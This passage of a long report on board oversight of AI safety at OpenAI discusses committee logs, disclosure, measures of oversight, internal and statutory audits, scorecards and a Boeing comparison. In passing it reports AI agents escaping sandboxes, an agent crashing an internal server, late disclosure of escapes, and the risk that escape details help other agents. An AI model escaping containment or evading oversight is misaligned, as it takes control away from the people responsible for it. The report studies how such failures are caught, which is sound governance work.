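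The campaign also asked whether the committee's contractual rights would survive if OpenAI sold shares to the public.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026. The restructuring was complete on 28 October 2025, so the report is late if the first year runs from then. But the agreement doesn't set a date, and OpenAI could argue that "annually" refers to the calendar or financial year.

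Paragraph 17 requires only evidence of progress toward the mission, so a report could satisfy the agreement without mentioning the SSC. OpenAI Group also writes the report, so the company would be describing the committee that oversees it. The Foundation could publish its own account of the SSC's work instead.

The agreement also requires OpenAI to make members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. This requirement doesn't mention the SSC, but OpenAI has to give the office "timely information" about its operations, and the two sides set the agenda in advance. California could therefore ask for Kolter to attend the next meeting and for a list of the SSC's open orders, without changing the agreement.

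### The case for and against disclosure

Directors may speak less freely if they expect a hostile lawyer to read their words. A member with a half-formed worry might keep quiet, and a manager might describe a fault as mildly as possible. The log can avoid some of this by recording decisions, evidence and reasons, but not who said what in discussion. It does name members who formally dissent, but they usually want their dissent on record.

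This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people who fear disclosure can move the real conversation elsewhere, as Ilya Sutskever did when he sent his accusations against Sam Altman by disappearing email. A committee can forbid members to give or change orders outside the log, but it can't stop them from talking off the record.

Lawyers may also worry that a log will help the company's opponents. An entry showing that directors knew of a fault in March and had still not fixed it by September would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff, who would otherwise have to search for it. But Delaware's courts have been harder on boards with no record of overseeing safety than on boards with a record of imperfect efforts. A good log also shows the reasons for a delay, which might be convincing. The directors most at risk from a log are those who let deadlines pass without asking why, and that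 risk is another reason to keep one.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. A directive that explains how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent do the same, or help criminals break into the company. The committee can put such details in a separate annex with fewer readers and refer to the annex by number in the log. Much of the danger passes once engineers have closed the route the agent used, so the company can publish the withheld details after that.

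Most of these problems are about who reads what, so a company can keep three versions.

| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | The committee, its staff, and the owner of each order | Every field, with technical details in annexes |
| Summary | Regulators, attorneys general and outside auditors | Each trigger, order, deadline and result, without details that would help an attacker |
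| Public counts | Anyone | Releases reviewed; delays, halts, refusals and conditions; orders overdue; typical time to closure |

Publishing the counts would take little effort and reveal almost nothing about security. Kolter has already disclosed two delays with no apparent harm. But the counts are easy to misread. A committee that never delays a release may be passive, or it may oversee a company whose staff catch problems early. Directors could also raise their total by issuing orders that management had already agreed to. The number of releases reviewed and the number of overdue orders would help readers interpret the counts, and the summary would let a regulator check whether the orders were serious.

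Management should not decide alone what to remove from the summary or the counts. OpenAI has accepted a useful rule for outside researchers. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced reviews of its safety work by four organisations, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's announcement of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The SSC's chair could apply the same rule to the committee's log.

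In a framework published on 16 September, OpenAI also committed to favour transparency about incidents themselves "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters adds that AI companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them. If OpenAI follows the framework, the public will hear about more incidents, and each disclosure could include a line stating whether the SSC issued an order and whether it is still open.

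## Judging whether the oversight works

A safety committee can have a strong mandate, meet every month and keep a careful log while management still makes every decision that matters. Five measures help an assessor tell whether the directors have any effect:

- the hours between staff detecting a problem and the committee hearing about it;
- the share of triggers that staff honour by escalating in time;
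- the share of directives that management completes on time and someone independent verifies;
- the number of cases in which the committee changed management's plan;
- the time members spend without management present.

### Measuring eight invented directives

Suppose in one year a committee hears about eight events that met a trigger, and issues a directive after each. The company's rules give staff 24 hours after detecting an event to tell the committee.

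| Directive | Hours from detection to committee | Completed | Independent check | Changed management's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retest a model before launch | 4 | On time | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Close a route out of a sandbox | 11 | 18 days late | Yes | No |
| 3. Turn on a missing monitor | 6 | On time | Yes | No |
| 4. Delay a release until a safeguard works | 20 | On time | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Notify an outside organisation of an intrusion | 9 | On time | No | No |
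| 6. Limit who can start copies of a model | 30 | On time | No | No |
| 7. Repair a fault that has come back | 410 | Still open, 40 days overdue | No | Yes |
| 8. Hand over a dissent missing from the papers | 14 | 5 days late | No | No |

The median delay in reaching the committee was 12.5 hours, but the mean was 63 hours because the returning fault took 17 days to reach the directors. An assessor should therefore ask for the longest delay too. The delay is also measured only from detection, which makes a company with poor monitoring look better than it is. If agents escape in May and staff first notice in July, the company can still report a delay of a few hours.

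In the log, staff met the 24-hour rule in six of eight cases, or 75%. But the log contains only events that the committee heard about. If the assessor searches the company's incident records and finds four more events that met a trigger but never reached the committee, the share falls to six of twelve, or 50%. Nobody can calculate this share properly from the committee's papers alone, and management can raise it by narrowing the triggers.

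Management could truthfully report that it had completed seven of the eight directives, or 88%. The figure falls to 63% if we count only the five it completed on time, and to 38% if we count only the three of those that someone independent checked. This measure is unfair to demanding committees, because directors who set hard tests will have more overdue directives than directors who accept management's word.

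The committee changed management's plan in three of eight cases and ordered what management had already proposed in the other five. Effective oversight can lower the share of plans changed, if managers have learned what the committee will refuse and no longer propose it, and managers can raise the share by padding their proposals with things they are happy to lose. Earlier drafts of the proposals would help an assessor tell why the share is low or high.

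Attendance records show what share of its meeting time the committee spent without management. If it met for 30 hours and executives were absent for three, the share is 10%. Those three hours add little to oversight if the directors talked only to each other, because none of them had run the tests. A better measure is the number of hours they spent with testers and incident responders while no executive was in the room.

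Eight directives are too few for fine distinctions. A committee that normally gets 60% of its directives completed on time and verified would still meet that standard on three or fewer of eight about 17% of the time. The percentages are most useful for choosing which entries to read closely.

A year without halts is hard to interpret, because the models may have been safe or the directors passive. If one release in ten deserves a delay, there is about a 28% chance that none of twelve releases does, and even an attentive committee would then have nothing to delay. An assessor could learn more from a drill that tests whether members notice a serious gap in the evidence when given the papers for an invented release.

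The measures are also more informative in pairs. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends matching each indicator of risk, such as a model's score on certain tasks, with an indicator of control, such as how often containment works. The higher the risk indicator, the better the control indicator has to be. An assessor could likewise compare halts with serious test failures. Few halts are reassuring if failures are falling, but worrying if failures are rising.

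Outsiders can't fully calculate any of the five measures for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal delays comes closest to providing the data for one, but he didn't say what management had planned in those cases. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has published when staff noticed the first warnings but not when the committee heard.

### An internal auditor who reports to the board

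Management shouldn't collect these figures alone, because the figures reflect on its own conduct. Most listed companies have an internal audit team that could do it. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should have one too. He means a team that evaluates how well the company manages risk, takes no part in the work it evaluates, and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

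Schuett starts from the problem that directors depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Another report from an executive wouldn't solve this. He distinguishes a chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, from a head of internal audit, who tells it how far to trust that account. At an AI developer, the risk officer might report that a model had passed its safety tests, and the head of audit might report that the testers had skipped the hardest ones.

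Schuett thinks auditors could also catch superficial compliance with a safety framework. Pausing is expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether anyone had seriously considered the alternative. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who fears the research lead could go to the auditors, who don't answer to management and could take the case to the board without making sensitive information public.

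Schuett acknowledges several limits to internal audit. Audits add friction, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and when Schuett wrote, nobody had developed methods for auditing a frontier developer. None of these companies appeared to have an internal audit team at the time, though he was relying on public information.

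Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three things such a team could examine:

- Models: whether the tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards are sound. These audits are the most expensive, can hold up a release and go out of date quickly.
- Systems: whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice. These audits cost less and stay valid for longer.
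- Governance: whether board oversight, escalation and release approvals work. These audits are the cheapest and last longest, because a company's structure changes slowly.

A governance audit would produce most of the five measures, but it can't replace the other two kinds of audit, because a test result may reach the directors within an hour and still be wrong if the test was poor. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases, mostly after customers had started using them.

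An internal audit team could also fill the assurance role in the EU's code of practice. Gomez and colleagues note that signatories may choose who carries out the assurance assessments, but must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois, and rules for auditors in California

Outside auditors are harder for executives to influence informally, but so far only Illinois requires frontier developers to hire them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an independent third party check every year whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

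The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law's main duties and up to $3 million for later ones. If Congress passes an AI safety law, developers can follow it instead of the Illinois law only if the federal law also requires independent audits.

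The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, lets the company protect its secrets by making auditors read documents on its premises or by restricting their notes. That version also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff enough power to carry out the framework.

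The text doesn't mention a board committee. The auditor should check whether directors performed any role the company's framework gives them in releases, but if the framework leaves them out, the auditor could find full compliance at a company whose board never discusses safety. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

From January 2029, a California law described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) will require anyone who sells or carries out audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to register with the state. Registered auditors may not review their own work. Their reports must describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had, which would help directors judge how far to rely on the findings.

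An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids this only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and join the company a month later.

AB 1405 doesn't require any developer to have an audit. Another new California law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations that assess AI models, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

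### Evaluators inside the company and critics outside it

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. OpenAI named the first four organisations in November. Embedded evaluators can watch tests and monitoring as they happen, so they could notice a missing monitor months before an annual auditor would. But they see the board's work only if the terms of their access include it. An evaluator who finds a serious fault could test the whole escalation process by asking a week later what the directors had heard about it.

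Public scorecards rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which grades developers on many aspects of safety. A scorecard lets readers compare companies and can pressure them to publish more. But a company can also raise its grade by describing a committee well, even if the committee does nothing.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they may miss | Who decides on their access |
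|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially everything, including board papers and unreleased models | Faults they lack the expertise to recognise | The board, if they really report to it |
| Outside auditors under the Illinois law | Whatever they need to check compliance with the safety framework | Decisions by directors that the framework doesn't cover | The law, though the company picks the auditor |
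| Embedded evaluators | Models, monitoring and staff at work | The committee's papers and discussions, unless their terms cover them | The company, by agreement |
| Scorecards and campaigners | Published documents, testimony and court filings | Anything the company keeps private | The company, except where a court forces disclosure |

### How a campaign scored OpenAI's commitments

The most detailed public assessment of OpenAI's governance is the one Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. Its five authors work for Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They are not neutral, since they campaigned over the restructuring and call it "a major loss for the public". For each of OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware, they looked for public evidence and gave a rating.

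| Rating | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| To be determined | 2 |

The most common rating, "presumed compliant", mostly means that the authors found no sign of a breach. For example, they gave it to the promise of regular meetings with the attorneys general, although nothing is public about how often those meetings happen or what they cover. This is generous to OpenAI and suggests that the authors' opposition to the restructuring didn't determine every rating.

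Four of the five "compliant" ratings concern things outsiders can check: OpenAI's headquarters are still in California, the nonprofit still holds the shares that let it appoint directors, the mission is unchanged, and the company's charter is still on its website. The fifth concerns the SSC's power to require safeguards and rests on Kolter's testimony. So the assessment is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has kept its formal structure, but it contains little about whether the committee does its job well.

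The three "potentially noncompliant" ratings are not equally well supported. One concerns the rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. That rating is based on the year's incidents, but an accident doesn't prove that anyone put profit first. The rating on staff and resources is better supported.

The third concerns the promise that most of the company's directors will be independent. Altman is the only executive on the board, so OpenAI keeps this promise under a narrow definition of independence. But by one count, six of the ten Foundation directors at the time, all of whom also sat on the company's board, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, so a delayed release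 could affect his own business.

Some of this has changed since September. Paul Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition for a second director who serves only the Foundation, and probably California's. OpenAI does not appear to have published the annual report on its mission by early December, so its record on that requirement looks worse than it did in September. California's lawsuit may eventually produce the internal records that were previously unavailable.

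Public critics rarely settle the questions they raise about a developer's safety practices. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, and outsiders had no audit to consult.

### What other industries can teach

Schuett reviews studies from other industries that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and a decline in perceived risk. Another study found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security, which is closer than those other outcomes to the problem of keeping an AI agent in its sandbox.

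These findings are encouraging but apply only partly to frontier AI developers. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so the auditors may not be the cause of the better results. A fall in perceived risk may only mean that people feel reassured. Fraud and accounting errors are also common enough for researchers to compare many companies, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the failures that matter most may not have happened yet.

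Boeing is a closer comparison, because its directors set up a safety committee after the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing would do well on speed of reporting, since the committee met about once every six weeks and management aimed to report significant incidents within 24 hours. But it would do badly on completing and verifying repairs, because the false certification of manufacturing steps continued through at least two years of reports.

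Three accidents are too few to show that Boeing's board committee made flying safer, even though nobody died in the door plug accident of January 2024, unlike in the two earlier crashes. Regulators and engineers also made many changes in those years. Boeing's case does show that a committee can receive frequent reports from a company that keeps failing to fix the problems they describe. An AI company's directors should therefore check which problems have verified fixes before they are reassured by how quickly they hear about them.

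Boeing's directors also had a safety standard set by a regulator. Campos and colleagues explain that the US aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, which is about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A director can ask whether a design meets that standard. No regulator has set a comparable limit for AI models, so an AI company's directors must judge for themselves how much risk to accept on everyone else's behalf.

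### Can directors restrain a frontier developer?

Some critics would say that boards are the wrong institution for this effort. Part-time directors learn about the company from management's papers, and Gomez and colleagues note that the computing power used in training grows four- or fivefold each year. A board that stops a release falls behind competitors that continue. The staff may revolt, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. On this view, only outside rules can restrain a developer, because they also bind its competitors.

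Even people who want stronger internal controls accept much of this. Schuett writes that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework" and that society will eventually need regulation. He adds that regulation might make internal audit compulsory, as it already is in banking. Directors have no public mandate to decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process.

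One argument for oversight inside the company is that outside rules need someone there with the authority to carry them out. OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026, and staff restarted the tests three days later. Stopping the restart would have required someone who could refuse it that week. An annual auditor would have learned of the decision months later, and an attorney general could have sued only after the damage. In theory, a regulator could station staff at every developer and give them the power to stop a test, but none of the laws described here provides for that.

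Governments face competitive pressure too. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that the United States and China expect to manage AI risks after they appear rather than constrain development beforehand. If so, strict outside rules may be a long way off. Existing state laws also depend partly on directors. California and Illinois require companies to share anonymous safety reports with their directors every quarter, which achieves little if the directors can't act on them.

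Critics are right that a board can't make other companies slow down, and Anthropic cited the problem of competition when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. But most of the failures in the Hugging Face case had little to do with competitors. Staff didn't connect several warnings, nobody turned on a monitor, and tests restarted before anyone had dealt with the models' behaviour. A committee that had its own staff and received information promptly could plausibly have caught some of these failures with a few days' delay.

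A legislature could make such a committee more likely to work by requiring each large developer to name a board committee, give it power over releases and restarts, and let the auditor check how many triggers staff had honoured. Directors would have a legal reason to insist on information, and executives could not treat the committee as optional. The Illinois law already provides for an auditor, so a fairly short amendment could add the other requirements.

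The record doesn't yet show whether directors can win a serious dispute with management. By Kolter's account, management has not resisted the SSC's delays. No frontier developer's board committee is publicly known to have faced the harder case of imposing a long delay over management's opposition while a competitor released a similar model.
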